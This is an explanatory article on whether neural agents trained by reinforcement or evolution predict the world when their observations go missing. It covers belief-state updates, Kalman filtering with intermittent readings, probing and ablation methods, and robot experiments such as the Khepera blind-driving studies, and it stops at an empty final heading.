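# Do trained neural agents keep predicting the world when their observations fail?

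## The question and the ways of testing it

In artificial intelligence, an agent is a system that repeatedly receives observations and chooses actions, such as a robot vacuum cleaner or a neural network that plays a video game from the pixels on the screen. Engineers often train such networks by reinforcement learning, which adjusts the network so that its actions earn more of a numerical reward. Even when the reward does not depend on any forecast, the network may develop a predictive world model, internal structure from which the agent can compute how its surroundings will change, given its actions.

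One way to test whether an agent predicts the world is to see how it acts when its observations are degraded, meaning missing, noisy, delayed, hidden by an obstacle or deliberately altered. For example, a camera may drop frames, a ball may roll behind a wall, or a sensor may stick at a wrong value. An agent that keeps acting well through a period of degraded observations must be relying on something other than a good current view. It may be relying on prediction, but it may also be relying on memory, habit, or feedback from its own movement that the experimenter forgot to cut off.

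Researchers use "world model" loosely. The Shanghai AI Laboratory's *A Definition and Roadmap for World Models* (2026) begins by acknowledging that the field has no consensus on what a world model is, what it should predict or how to build one. Li, Viégas and Wattenberg's *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn a "World Model"?* (2025) requires only that the network represent the current state of the world in some nontrivial way, and leaves the effects of actions to later work. A predictive world model must meet a stronger requirement, because representing the current state is not by itself enough to predict the state ten steps later.

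Some agents have an explicit world model, a separate part that engineers build or train to predict. *World Models* (Ha and Schmidhuber, 2018) describes a simple one for a car-racing game. One network compresses each video frame into a short list of numbers. A second network learns to predict the next list from the current one, the action taken and its own memory. A small controller with 867 adjustable parameters then steers, using the compressed frame and the second network's memory. It averaged 906 points with that memory and 632 without it. The memory holds traces of the past as well as a forecast, so the gain alone does not show which of them helped. An implicit world model is predictive structure that arises in an agent trained only to do its task. It is harder to find because nobody knows in advance where in the network to look.

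### Partial observation and memory

Kaelbling, Littman and Cassandra (1998), in *Planning and acting in partially observable stochastic domains*, describe a robot in a large office building. It sometimes stays put when it should move, and sometimes a corridor looks like a corner. Its environment is partially observable, meaning that the robot cannot determine the full state from its current observation. A robot that turned each observation directly into an action would do the same thing in every place that looked the same.

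Observations can be incomplete even when the sensors work. Hausknecht and Stone (2015) point out in *Deep Recurrent Q-Learning for Partially Observable MDPs* that a single frame of the video game Pong shows the ball's position but not its direction of travel, so the agent has to combine frames.

In principle, an agent could keep its whole history of observations and actions. A more compact summary is the belief state, which is the probability of each possible state of the environment, given that history. Kaelbling and colleagues explain that once an agent has the correct belief state, no further detail about the past would improve its decisions.

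Neural networks with memory work on a similar pattern. A recurrent network carries an internal memory from one time step to the next, in a vector of numbers called the hidden state. Lambrechts, Bolland and Ernst (2022), in *Recurrent networks, hidden states and beliefs in partially observable environments*, set the two updates side by side:

hidden state: hₜ = u(hₜ₋₁; aₜ₋₁, oₜ)

belief state: bₜ = f(bₜ₋₁; aₜ₋₁, oₜ)

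Each equation takes the old summary, the last action a and the new observation o, and returns a new summary. A recurrent network therefore has the right form to track a belief state. That form alone is little evidence that it does, because a hidden state that just stored the latest observation would also satisfy the first equation.

### Predict, then correct

The function f has a known form. Write s for a state of the environment and s′ for the state that follows it. Let P(s′ | s, a) be the probability that action a leads from s to s′, and O(o | s′) the probability of observation o in state s′. Then

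b′(s′) ∝ O(o | s′) × Σₛ P(s′ | s, a) b(s)

where ∝ means "proportional to", because the results still need rescaling so that they add up to 1.

The sum on the right is the prediction, which combines where the action would have led from every state the agent might have been in. The factor O(o | s′) is the correction. It raises the probability of states that fit the new observation and lowers that of the rest.

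Kaelbling and colleagues give an example with four cells in a row. The third is the goal, which looks different from the others. A move succeeds with probability 0.9 and otherwise goes the opposite way, and an agent that runs into the end of the row stays where it is. The agent starts with probability one third on each of cells 1, 2 and 4, then moves east. The prediction step gives probabilities of 0.067, 0.300, 0.333 and 0.300 for the four cells. If the agent then sees an ordinary cell, the goal's probability drops to zero, and rescaling the others gives 0.100, 0.450, 0 and 0.450.

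With the sensor dead, the agent would be left with the first set of numbers, which includes the goal. A dead sensor provides no observation, so it can't rule anything out the way a working sensor that shows no goal can.

In the formula, a dead sensor gives the same reading in every state, so O(o | s′) is a constant and disappears in the rescaling. Only the prediction step remains:

b′(s′) = Σₛ P(s′ | s, a) b(s)

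Repeating this step is open-loop prediction, which means predicting several steps ahead with no new observations to correct the result. However, the factor disappears only if the failure does not depend on the state. When a ball vanishes behind a screen, its disappearance is evidence that it is behind the screen, and a correct update would use that evidence.

The Kalman filter, a standard tool for tracking vehicles and aircraft, consists of the same two steps for the case where all uncertainty follows a bell curve. An estimate x̂ and an error variance P (a matrix, if there are several quantities to track) then stand in for the full list of probabilities. Sinopoli, Schenato and colleagues, in *Kalman Filtering with Intermittent Observations*, write it so that readings can go missing:

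predict: x̂ ← A x̂, P ← A P Aᵀ + Q

correct: x̂ ← x̂ + γK(y − C x̂), P ← P − γK C P

A describes how the system moves, Q is the randomness of that movement, y is the sensor reading and C relates readings to states. An agent's own action would add a known term to the first line. The gain K sets how far a reading moves the estimate. It is large when the estimate is uncertain and small when the sensor is noisy. The switch γ is 1 if a reading arrives and 0 if it does not. Sinopoli and colleagues derive the switch by treating a lost reading as one with infinite noise, so the second line leaves the estimate unchanged.

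They also show that a predictor with a perfect model can still lose track of the world. In one of their examples, each step multiplies any existing error by 1.25. The average squared error stays bounded only if more than 36% of readings arrive, and below that rate it grows without limit. So an agent that fails in a long blackout may still have a flawless model, because small errors can grow even when the model is right.

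### Ten steps in the dark

In a hypothetical long corridor, an agent moves forward one cell per step, except that with probability 0.1 it slips and stays where it is. Its sensor fails at cell 0, and it takes ten more steps.

The number of successful moves follows a binomial distribution with mean 10 × 0.9 = 9 and variance 10 × 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.9, so the standard deviation is about 0.95. An agent that relies on its last observation acts as if it were still at cell 0, and it is wrong by 9 cells on average. An agent that predicts its position expects to be at cell 9, which is exactly right 39% of the time and within one cell 93% of the time.

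The gap widens as the blackout lengthens. After 100 blind steps, holding the last observation gives an average error of 90 cells, while the predictor's standard deviation is only 3.

The Kalman filter gives the same mean and variance here, adding 0.9 to the estimate and 0.09 to the variance at each step. Suppose the sensor returns after ten steps with a reading of cell 7 and an error variance of 0.9. The gain is 0.9 / (0.9 + 0.9) = 0.5, so the estimate moves halfway to the reading, from cell 9 to cell 8, and the variance drops to 0.45. After a shorter blackout, the same reading would have moved the estimate less.

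### Four explanations for the same behaviour

If the agent's task is to turn into a doorway at about cell 9, and it does so in the dark, prediction would explain this, but so might other things.

The easiest rival explanation to exclude is that the agent reacts only to its current input. With the sensor dead, an agent without memory receives the same blank at every step, so it cannot time a turn for the tenth step, except by luck if its choices are partly random. An agent that holds only its last observation fails for a similar reason, because that observation is of cell 0 throughout.

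*Linear Recurrent Memory Suffices to Distil a World-Model Policy for Robot Air Hockey* (Fan and Obst, 2026) describes a test that excludes both at once. A simulated robot arm defends a goal while puck tracking fails. The test uses pairs of shots in which the observation is identical when the blackout begins, but the puck is heading for opposite sides of the goal. An agent that uses only that observation must fail to save at least one shot of each pair. With a 400-millisecond blackout, an agent with recurrent memory saved 96.9% of shots and one without memory saved 33.3%.

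A timed routine is more troublesome, because an agent that has learned "walk ten steps, then turn" finds the doorway without estimating where it is. In *An Open-Loop Baseline for Reinforcement Learning Locomotion Tasks*, Raffin, Sigaud and colleagues (2023) made simulated robots walk, hop and swim without sensors by driving each joint with a sine wave of adjustable size and timing. Across five standard tasks, this controller scored about as well as PPO, a widely used reinforcement learning method, though below the best method they tried. On a real four-legged robot, it walked at 0.36 metres per second, compared with 0.04 for the best method's controller. So a robot that keeps walking after losing its sensors is not necessarily predicting anything.

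Memorised routines can also score well in games. *Revisiting the Arcade Learning Environment* (2017) describes an algorithm called the Brute, which searches for good sequences of actions in old Atari games and repeats the best one it has found. This works because the games are deterministic, so the same actions from the start always lead to the same result. In Asterix, the Brute scored 6,909, about twice the 3,501 scored by DQN, a learning agent that responds to the screen.

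The remaining explanation is that the agent predicts from its own actions. Under normal conditions, a predictor can behave exactly like an agent following a well-timed routine, so the test has to change those conditions. In the corridor, the experimenter could hold the agent still for four of the ten steps while still giving it a record of the actions carried out. An agent following the routine would still turn after ten steps. A predictor would estimate that it had moved only 6 × 0.9 = 5.4 cells, so it should walk further before turning.

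The air hockey result leaves this question open. The defender's memory must hold some information about the puck's earlier motion. The defender might use it to compute the puck's path through the blackout, or it might commit to the left or right side before the blackout starts. Fan and Obst also trained smaller networks to copy the defender, and one with a linear memory update did as well as the original. They take this as a sign that the memory mostly carries information forward without transforming it. That seems plausible, but the finding is also compatible with prediction, because position plus velocity times elapsed time is a linear calculation.

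### Removing and altering the input

The input-removal test cuts off some or all observations while the agent acts and measures how its behaviour or predictions change. Hausknecht and Stone ran an early version with Flickering Pong, in which each frame had a 50% chance of going blank. A recurrent network that received one frame at a time played well. If an agent's behaviour persists without the removed observations, that result alone shows only that something other than the missing input supports it. This could be any kind of memory or routine, or a sensor that is still running.

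A collapse is even harder to interpret, because blank input may itself disrupt the network. Researchers who study image classifiers call this missingness bias. *Missingness Bias in Model Debugging* (2022) reports that once a quarter of an image was blanked out, a standard network's outputs had little to do with what was still visible. *Missingness Bias Calibration in Feature Attribution Explanations* (2026) traces the problem to the fact that blanked inputs often fall outside the training distribution, the range of inputs used in training. A network that was never trained on all-black frames can respond to one arbitrarily.

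Raffin and colleagues found the same thing in agents. When they set a single sensor to zero in trained walking robots, performance fell sharply for their strongest learning method. But when they trained that method with noise on the same sensor, it learned to do without the sensor, which showed that the sensor had never been needed. An experimenter who saw only the first result could have wrongly concluded that the robot depended on that sensor for its view of the world.

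The usual remedy is to withhold some observations during training. Observational dropout, for example, withholds them at random. If the agent then fails when observations are missing, the failure can't be blamed on unfamiliarity. But if it succeeds, that shows only that training with missing observations can produce an agent that copes with them. It is weaker evidence of what ordinary training would have produced.

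What replaces the missing observation also matters. *A Geometric Theory of Cognition for Machine Intelligence* (2025) compares zeros with a repeat of the last valid observation. A repeated frame is a false observation. In the corridor it would keep showing cell 0, so an agent that relied on its sensor would move its estimate back toward that cell at every step. A good predictor could therefore do worse with repeated frames than with zeros, even though repeated frames are more familiar.

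False inputs can also be used to test for a forecast. If the experimenter shifts a reading by a few cells, a purely reactive agent should follow it all the way. An agent that weighs the reading against a forecast should move only part of the way, and further after a longer blackout, when its forecast is less certain. Checking the effect of blackout length matters because an agent that only averages its recent inputs would also move part of the way. An agent that follows the false reading completely may still have a forecast, because trusting a sensor completely was the right thing to learn if it was always accurate in training.

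The other option is to perturb the dynamics, the rules by which the world responds to actions. In *Revisiting the Arcade Learning Environment*, the game repeated the previous action, with probability 0.25, in place of the one chosen. The Brute's score in Asterix fell from 6,909 to 308, while DQN's fell from 3,501 to 3,123. A collapse like the Brute's suggests that the agent follows a fixed routine. An agent that still scores well is correcting itself somehow, but if the screen is visible, it can do that by looking at it.

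### Reading, erasing and editing the network's activity

Behaviour alone may never answer the question, so researchers also examine the network's internal activity. The most common tool is the probe, a small model trained to estimate a chosen quantity from that activity. For a blind agent in the corridor, researchers would train the probe to estimate the agent's current cell from its hidden state.

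A successful probe shows that the information is available, but not that the agent uses it. In *Probing the Probing Paradigm* (2020), Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy trained language networks on versions of a task that did not require a particular grammatical property. Probes could still read the property from the networks, sometimes with around 80% accuracy.

The probe may also do the computing itself. To check for one version of this problem, Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, proposed training the same kind of probe on randomly assigned labels, which it can only memorise, and subtracting its accuracy there from its accuracy on the real task. If the difference is small, the probe is probably powerful enough to learn almost anything. Belinkov (2021), in *Probing Classifiers*, reviews this and other baselines, including probing a network with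 random weights, from which a probe can often recover a surprising amount of information.

These checks would probably miss one case in the corridor. Suppose the hidden state contains only the last observed cell and a count of the steps since then. The expected position is the last cell plus 0.9 times the count. A linear probe, the simplest kind in common use, can learn that sum and output the right position even though the agent never calculated it. Similarly, Li and colleagues point out that a window of recent observations can already contain the full state of a system, so finding that state inside a network doesn't prove that the network computed it. A fair comparison would train the same probe on only the last observation and the elapsed time, and would vary the agent's actions so that elapsed time no longer predicts position.

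According to *Excess Separability* (2026), when a linear probe fails, it shows only that the property is not linearly readable where the experimenter looked. The agent could still store it in another layer or in a nonlinear form.

Ablation means removing or zeroing part of a network, or of its memory, to see what depends on it. Fan and Obst erased the air hockey defender's recurrent memory at the moment tracking failed, and its save rate dropped from 96.0% to 50.2%. An erased memory might be as unfamiliar to the network as a blank frame, which could have explained the drop, so they also erased it while the puck was still visible. That had no effect, so the first erasure likely destroyed information the agent needed. The test does not show what kind of information, since erasure would hurt both an agent that stores the puck's last direction and one that computes its path. And if an ablation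 has no effect, the network may hold a second copy of the erased information elsewhere.

Intervention is a stronger test, in which the experimenter changes a particular piece of the network's internal activity and checks whether its behaviour changes to match. *A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems* (2026) describes this kind of work on a network that predicts legal moves in a board game. Probes could read the state of the board from the network, but not from an untrained copy with random weights. When researchers altered the network's internal representation of the board, its predicted moves shifted to fit the altered position. This is good evidence that the network uses that representation. It may use other things as well. Li and colleagues note that a network of this type, trained on the game Othello, also relied on brittle rules of thumb.

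To test prediction over time, *Low-Rank Dynamics-Effective Latent Carriers for Counterfactual Rollout in Learned World Models* (2026) requires that a single edit to the hidden state produce the intended later trajectory, not just change the next output. That trajectory must also differ from those that follow no edit, a random edit, or an edit aimed at a different target. In the corridor, the experimenter would change the agent's internal position from cell 3 to cell 6 during the blackout, and the agent should then turn about three cells too early.

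In *RolloutFaith*, Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026) measured how long such edits last in three explicit world models. They let each model run on its own predictions, then replaced its internal activity at one step with the activity the real observation would have produced. In one model of a platform game, this raised the accuracy of the predicted terrain from 72.2% to 96.4%. Eight steps later, accuracy was 70.0% with the edit and 61.3% without it, so the gain had shrunk from 24.2 percentage points to 8.7.

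Ten other methods had to estimate the right edit without access to the real observation. They mostly had little effect, although direct replacement had improved later predictions in all nine combinations of model and task. So an edit may have no effect because the edit itself is wrong.

### Changing the rules in the dark

Most of these tests do not rule out one rival explanation, which is that the agent still has sensory input the experimenter failed to cut off. A robot without a camera may still register its joint angles or its contact with a wall. Such an agent would find the doorway and pass the test in which it is held still. Its hidden state would contain the right position, and editing that position might well change its behaviour.

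Changing the dynamics during the blackout can reveal whether an agent is predicting its position or still sensing it. Suppose the experimenter secretly raises the chance of slipping from 0.1 to 0.5 once the sensor is dead. After ten steps, the agent has moved only 5 cells on average. A predictor cannot detect the change, so it still estimates 9 cells and should be wrong by about 4. An agent with a working sensor will be roughly right. The table gives the average position each kind of agent would use for its decision after ten blind steps.

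| Agent | Nothing changed | Held still for 4 steps, on record | Slip chance secretly raised to 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reacts to current input | none | none | none |
| Holds last observation | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Replays a timed routine | 9 | 9 | 9 |
| Predicts from its own actions | 9 | 5.4 | 9 |
| Uses a sensor left running | 9 | 5.4 | 5 |
| *True average position* | *9* | *5.4* | *5* |

Only the predictor is right in the second case and wrong in the third. The size and direction of its error matter because an agent that merely fails under strange conditions will also be wrong, but not reliably by 4 cells in the direction its old dynamics imply. An agent that follows the secret change must be sensing something, but it could still have a predictive model and be using the leftover sensor to correct it. The experimenter would have to find that sensor, cut it off and run the test again.

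## Evolved robots that drive blind, and others that cope without predicting

In the early 2000s, three researchers in Sweden tried to get a robot to drive on its own predictions. The idea came from *Conscious thought as simulation of behaviour and perception* (Hesslow, 2002), which proposed that people think by simulating action and perception. This simulation hypothesis assumes that the brain can prepare an action without carrying it out, that it can produce the activity of perceiving something that isn't there, and that preparing an action can set off the perception that would normally follow that action. A prepared action could then lead to an imagined view, which could lead to another prepared action, and so on through a long series of moves that the person never makes.

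Some of the evidence comes from blindfolded people, who take about as long to walk to a familiar place as to imagine walking there. In an older experiment by Lee and Thompson, people looked around a room, put on blindfolds, and walked to marks on the floor and avoided obstacles almost as accurately as when they could see.

Hesslow and his colleagues Jirenhed and Ziemke wanted to know whether a small neural network could do something similar. If a network can predict its next sensor readings from its current readings and its action, it can keep predicting with the sensors off by using each prediction as its next input. This is called open-loop prediction, and the robot has to steer by it.

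### Accurate predictions and missed turns

Jirenhed, Hesslow and Ziemke (2001), in *Exploring Internal Simulation of Perception in Mobile Robots*, simulated the Khepera, a round two-wheeled robot about 55 millimetres across with eight infrared sensors that detect nearby walls. The controller was a recurrent network with one input for each sensor. Between the inputs and outputs were three hidden units, whose activity served as the network's memory. Two outputs drove the wheels, and eight more gave the predicted sensor readings.

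The researchers evolved this network with a genetic algorithm. They tested 150 networks with different connection strengths, selected the 60 best drivers, and from those kept the 30 most accurate predictors. They made the next generation from copies of these 30 with small random changes, and repeated the process 500 times.

The evolved robots could drive around a set of corridors and predict some of their sensor readings quite well. The researchers took the 20 best predictors from each of two environments and let each robot drive for 200 or 250 steps with its sensors working. Then they cut off the sensors for ten steps and fed the network its own predictions instead. Each robot went through five such blackouts, with 40 normal steps in between.

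The two robots that Jirenhed and colleagues describe in detail hit a wall only once between them, but in most cases they failed to start a turn when they should have. Ziemke, Jirenhed and Hesslow (2005), in *Internal simulation of perception*, report that a typical robot missed the start of a turn twice, turned the wrong way once, and in another blackout correctly continued a turn it had already begun.

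The front sensors caused the trouble. Their range is about the width of the robot, so they fire only when it is about to hit something. Suppose a front sensor is active for five steps in every 50. A network that always predicts "no change" for this sensor is wrong only twice in those 50 steps, when the sensor switches on and when it switches off, so it is right 96% of the time. That left little selection pressure for better predictions. But the robot has to turn when the sensor switches on, so that is the change it most needs to predict. The error also perpetuates itself in a blackout, because a network that predicts an inactive front sensor keeps predicting one until real sensor input returns.

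The network may not have been able to predict any better anyway. The sensor range was so short that readings halfway down a corridor were much the same as those just before the end wall came into view. To predict the wall, the network would have had to remember how far the robot had driven, using only three hidden units. Jirenhed and colleagues name both the small network and the short range as possible causes.

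### A full round in the dark

Ziemke and colleagues next gave the simulated robot a different sensor and a simpler world, a square circuit of four equally long corridors with a vertical rod standing beyond the end of each. The new sensor covered an angle of about 30 degrees and reached about 30 centimetres, more than five times as far as the old ones. It detected only the rods, so the robot had to avoid walls it could not sense. The sensor's readings rose gradually as the robot approached a rod.

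They also split the controller into two feedforward networks, which have no memory of earlier inputs. The driving network had ten sensor inputs, five hidden units and two outputs for the wheels. The prediction network took the ten sensor values and the two wheel commands, passed them through ten hidden units, and produced ten predicted sensor values. They had also tried recurrent networks, but this arrangement worked best.

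They evolved the driving network first, with working sensors, and scored it at every step by

f = vₗ + vᵣ − |vₗ − vᵣ|

where vₗ and vᵣ are the speeds of the left and right wheels, on a scale where 1 is full speed forward, 0.5 is standing still and 0 is full speed backward. The formula equals twice the speed of the slower wheel. Driving straight ahead at full speed therefore earns 2 points per step, standing still earns 1, and spinning on the spot with one wheel forward and one backward earns 0. A network's fitness was its total over ten runs from random starting points. A robot that crashed early lost the points it could have earned later.

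Next they evolved the prediction network, scoring it with the same formula. The robot now drove blind, using only predicted input, and the network scored well if the robot drove well. The score did not reward the network for matching the real sensor readings.

The best robots could drive blind for a whole round of the circuit, which took more than 100 steps and four well-timed turns. When plotted, their blind path is hard to tell apart from the one they followed with working sensors. Some robots kept going for hundreds of steps, though many attempts eventually ended in a collision. Success also depended on driving style. Some driving networks steered the robot straight at the rod and then turned sharply, and no prediction network enabled them to do this blind.

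The self-generated input looked nothing like the real input in any of the prediction networks that Ziemke and colleagues evolved. To find out how the robot managed to drive on such input, they looked at the five hidden units of one driving network.

With working sensors, a single hidden unit, unit 2, controlled the turns. It had a strong positive connection to the right wheel and stayed active while a rod was in view. Near the end of a corridor, the robot veered until the rod left its field of view. Unit 2 then became inactive, the right wheel slowed, and the robot turned right for five steps until the next rod appeared.

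When the robot drove blind, unit 2 stayed fully active throughout and had no part in the turns. Units 1 and 3, which both inhibit the right wheel, produced them, and each turn took four steps rather than five. Several of the self-generated inputs changed smoothly from step to step, whereas the real ones changed abruptly. Ziemke and colleagues concluded that these self-generated inputs served as a counter for the steps since the robot's last turn.

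The blind robot needed a counter because accurate predictions would have kept it turning right forever. In the middle of a turn, no rod is in view, and the real input stays at the same low pattern for several steps. The prediction network was feedforward, so if it had reproduced that pattern exactly, it would have predicted the same pattern at every later step. The robot could keep time only by encoding it in the predicted input values, so those values could not match the real ones.

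### Prediction or a timed routine?

Ziemke and colleagues doubted whether to call this a simulation of perception. They noted that the hidden units' activity was somewhat more similar across the two conditions than the inputs were, and that the blind activity of units 1 and 3 could be seen as a rough copy of their normal activity. But they added that some similarity was to be expected, because the hidden units have to produce similar wheel commands in both conditions.

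A timed routine seems the simpler explanation. The four corridors were equally long and every turn was to the right, so the robot could complete a round by repeating a routine of about 25 steps four times. The four turns are therefore weaker evidence of prediction than four different turns would have been. One of the failed runs is also consistent with a timed routine. The robot began its first turn too early and would have crashed, but when the researchers removed the walls and rods, it traced nearly the same square, tilted and displaced. A blind predictor with a slightly wrong starting estimate would have done that too, so the run doesn't rule out either explanation.

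A counter may be more than a fixed routine, because at constant speed a robot that counts steps has the same information as one that estimates its position. The prediction network received the wheel commands, so it could in principle have slowed its count whenever the wheels slowed. Holding the robot still for a few steps, as in the corridor example, would show whether it did. Another test would be to start the blackout at different points along a corridor. If the robot still turned in the right place, its last real sensor readings must have set the counter, and the count would be a crude estimate of its position. Ziemke and colleagues ran neither test.

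Hesslow had cited an early report of this work as showing that simple associations between actions and their sensory consequences are enough for internal simulation. The analysis of the hidden units doesn't support that reading. The prediction network learned to associate one self-generated pattern with the next, and those patterns had little relation to what the robot would have sensed.

### Any kind of memory may be enough

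If the loop from output to input was working as a memory, a network that already has a memory should gain nothing from it. *Categorisation through internal simulation of perception and behaviour* (van Dartel, Postma and van den Herik, 2004) tested this on a simpler task. A robot with four sensors moves along the bottom row of a grid 20 columns wide. An object falls towards it, dropping one row and drifting two columns to the left or right at each step. The robot has to catch small objects and avoid large ones. It receives no sensor input for the last few steps of the fall.

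They evolved three kinds of controller: a feedforward network with hidden units, a feedforward network without them, and a recurrent network. They evolved each kind with and without extra outputs that fed back into the sensor inputs at the next step. The feedforward networks did slightly better with this feedback for most lengths of blackout, but the recurrent network did not. When the blackout covered the entire fall, every controller performed at chance.

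The feedback gave feedforward networks their only memory of whether the object was drifting left or right. Any signal that preserves this direction will help, even if it doesn't resemble a future sensor reading. Van Dartel and colleagues concluded that coping with hidden input may depend on recurrence in general, and that the simulation hypothesis may be too specific. They also criticised Ziemke and colleagues for not comparing their robots with robots that could not feed predictions back.

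The benefit may have been small because the task was forgiving. A catch counts if the centres of the robot and the object end up within 4.5 columns of each other, so a robot directly below a small object could stop for the last two steps, fall four columns behind and still catch it. Van Dartel and colleagues also did not check what the feedback signals contained. Their result shows that the feedforward networks used the loop, but not that they used it to predict anything.

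### A racing car with flickering sensors

The two Khepera experiments differed in sensors, environment, type of network and length of evolution, as well as in what the researchers selected for, so it is hard to tell how much of the improvement came from selecting for good driving instead of accurate prediction. *Sensorless but not Senseless* (Marques, Togelius and colleagues, 2007), a study of simulated car racing, separates the effects of selecting for each much better.

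The researchers took one controller that drove well with working sensors, averaging 2.84 laps in the allotted time, and left it unchanged. Its inputs came from six wall sensors, a speed reading and a sensor for the next waypoint. They then attached a separate prediction network that supplied the controller's input whenever the sensors failed. According to Togelius's doctoral thesis, *Optimization, Imitation and Innovation* (2007), the sensors had a 20% chance of failing at each normal step, and each failure lasted a random number of steps, up to 10 or, in some experiments, 20. By those figures, the car was blind about half of the time with the shorter blackouts and about two thirds of the time with the longer ones.

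They made the prediction networks in three ways. They trained some on recorded drives to reduce the prediction error, using backpropagation, the standard method of adjusting a network's connections. They evolved others to reduce the same error, and a third group only to make the car drive further, with no reward for accurate predictions.

Networks optimized for accurate prediction did little to keep the car on the track, whether the researchers trained or evolved them and however much data they used. Networks evolved for driving did far better, though their prediction errors were much higher. Across all the networks, higher prediction error correlated with better driving. Since evolution also failed when it selected for accuracy, the goal mattered more than the method.

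The obvious substitutes for a prediction did badly. With zeros as input, the controller accelerated and turned left. With the last real reading, it kept doing whatever it had been doing when the blackout began. That often meant driving into a wall, because it made constant small steering corrections even on straight stretches.

Togelius was not sure how the successful networks worked. He had thought they might brake until the sensors came back, but the car usually kept its speed and took different actions depending on the last real reading. In reply to a reader of a blog post also called *Sensorless but not senseless*, Togelius (2007) explained that the networks worked on new tracks but not with new controllers. An accurate forecast of the sensors should help any controller that can drive with those sensors. A network that helps only one controller has more likely learned which inputs make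 that controller do something sensible. Togelius describes such networks as extensions of the controller.

In a second task, the sensors never failed but their readings arrived late, usually by three steps. As in the first task, networks evolved for driving helped, while networks made for accuracy mostly made things worse. Only one network worked with delays of more than five steps, and it drove tolerably with delays of up to 20. It seemed especially good at hitting walls with the back of the car, so that it never got stuck or lost its direction.

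The high errors rule out a literal forecast of the sensor readings, but a network could still have estimated where the car was heading and turned that estimate into whatever input produced the right steering. The networks may also have done something simpler than forecasting. Togelius notes that his team never tried a hand-written rule, such as setting the steering and engine to neutral whenever the sensors read zero, and that such a rule might have beaten all of their networks.

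The predictions may also have been inaccurate because these networks saw only one past reading and one action, a limit that doesn't apply to prediction in general. Togelius thinks this was too little information to predict the next reading well enough. A small error in one step then becomes part of the input for the next. Later researchers trained larger networks with most of their observations withheld, also without a prediction target, and some of those networks came to produce recognisable forecasts.

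### The world as its own model

An agent that copes without forecasts fits the views of the roboticist Rodney Brooks, who argued from the 1980s on that robots should respond to the world directly instead of building descriptions of it. He summed this up in the claim that the world is its own best model. In passages quoted by a historical review named after his best-known paper, *Intelligence without Representation*, Brooks objects only to the traditional objective model, in which the robot keeps an up-to-date entry for each thing in the world. The review also quotes his complaint that critics often took him to oppose every kind of representation.

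Several good arguments support his position. A stored model goes out of date when the world changes. Its errors can also accumulate, as in Sinopoli and colleagues' tracking example, and a new observation removes them without extra computation. A robot can also change what its sensors receive by moving, and it may be able to move so that the right response to each reading is simple. Designers are also likely to assume that an agent that behaves well uses the solution they would have built, which often includes a model.

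Some evidence from the time went against Brooks. Ziemke and colleagues cite experiments by Gross and others in which robots that anticipated their sensor readings drove faster and collided less often than purely reactive ones, because they started to avoid obstacles sooner. Brooks's argument also leaves open what a robot should do when it can't sense the world. According to *Brooks* (2003), a set of course notes from the University at Buffalo, a robot uses the world as its model by continually monitoring and sensing it.

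### A robot whose motors disturb its sensors

A stronger test of Brooks's position would give agents a problem that prediction solves perfectly and see whether they solve it some other way. Garner and Egbert (2022) built such a test in *Embodiment enables non-predictive ways of coping with self-caused sensory stimuli*. They started by asking why people can't tickle themselves. The classical answer is that the brain predicts the sensations its own movements will cause and subtracts them from what it feels.

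Their simulated robot is a disc with two wheels and two light sensors, one on the left of its front and one on the right. It has to reach a lamp and stay near it. The controller is a recurrent network of ten neurons, two for the sensors, two for the motors and six in between. Each motor disturbs the sensor on its own side, so that the network receives

s′ = (1 − λ)s + λψ(m)

where s is the true light reading, m is the motor's activity between −1 and 1, ψ is the disturbance it causes, and λ sets the mixture. Garner and Egbert used λ = 0.5.

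Predicting the disturbance and subtracting it would solve this exactly. Suppose the true reading is 0.4, the motor runs at 0.8, and the disturbance is the square of the motor activity, 0.64. The network receives 0.2 + 0.32 = 0.52. If it calculates the 0.32 from its own motor command and subtracts it, 0.2 remains, which is half of the true reading. The network had the connections to do this, since its motor neurons feed back to the six middle neurons, and networks of this type can approximate any smooth function.

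Garner and Egbert first evolved robots without any disturbance. The best one had an odd but effective method. It drove backwards when it detected no light, and when it detected light, it drove forwards until the light was gone. As it reversed, it would pass close to the lamp, and its right sensor would suddenly detect the light at short range. The robot then drove forwards, turning gently left, until the lamp was behind it again. Because it turned by different amounts in the two directions, it didn't retrace the same line, and it stayed near the lamp indefinitely. Garner and Egbert used this robot's population as the starting point for three more rounds of evolution, each with a different disturbance.

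**A disturbance with a threshold.** Here ψ was close to 1 when a motor ran at more than half power in either direction, and close to 0 otherwise. The best evolved robot slowed down, although speed counted towards fitness and it could have kept its full speed by subtracting the disturbance. Its left motor, which had ranged from −0.96 to 0.10 in the ancestor, now stayed between −0.42 and −0.32, so the left sensor was never disturbed. From some starting positions, the robot also kept the right motor mostly below the threshold and used the ancestor's back-and-forth method. From others, it circled the lamp with its left sensor towards the light and ran the right motor hard, which swamped only the sensor that faced away.

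**A disturbance that grows with the square of the motor activity.** With ψ = m², any movement causes some disturbance. The evolved robot again kept its left motor within a narrow range. It let the right motor run freely, but controlled when it surged. When the lamp suddenly came into view, the right sensor spiked and the right motor surged in response. The surge disturbed the same sensor while it was already responding to the lamp, so the disturbance added to the signal instead of hiding it. This could have become a loop in which the motor kept exciting its own sensor, but the surge drove the robot forwards until the lamp was out of view, and the network's response faded after its first peak even if the stimulus continued.

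**A disturbance that never settles.** In both of these cases, a robot could make the disturbance constant, and so easy to ignore, by holding its motors steady. Garner and Egbert therefore also used a wave that swings between 0 and 1, and swings faster the harder the motor works. The evolved robot separated light from disturbance by their speed. In the dark, its sensor neurons reached their maximum output only at the peaks of the wave. With the lamp in view, even the troughs kept them at maximum, so a dip in output meant that there was no light. The robot's behaviour made the difference in speed easier to detect. It ran its motors harder than the ancestor did, which sped up the wave, and it moved around the lamp more slowly, which lengthened each spell of light.

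These robots had come to depend on the disturbance. When Garner and Egbert removed the squared disturbance from the robot that had evolved with it, the robot reached the lamp from only two of 12 starting positions, and stayed there in only one. This result alone doesn't rule out subtraction, because a network that subtracts an expected disturbance will also go wrong when the disturbance is absent. The motor records are better evidence against subtraction, because a robot that could cancel the disturbance would not need to hold one motor below the threshold or time the other to the lamp.

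The design somewhat favoured such solutions. Every population began with robots that were already good at finding the lamp, and a small change to their movements was probably easier to evolve than a new circuit for prediction. A different starting point, a larger network or a task with less freedom of movement might have given another result. The study does establish that success on a problem that prediction would solve is not by itself evidence of prediction.

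### From disturbed input to missing input

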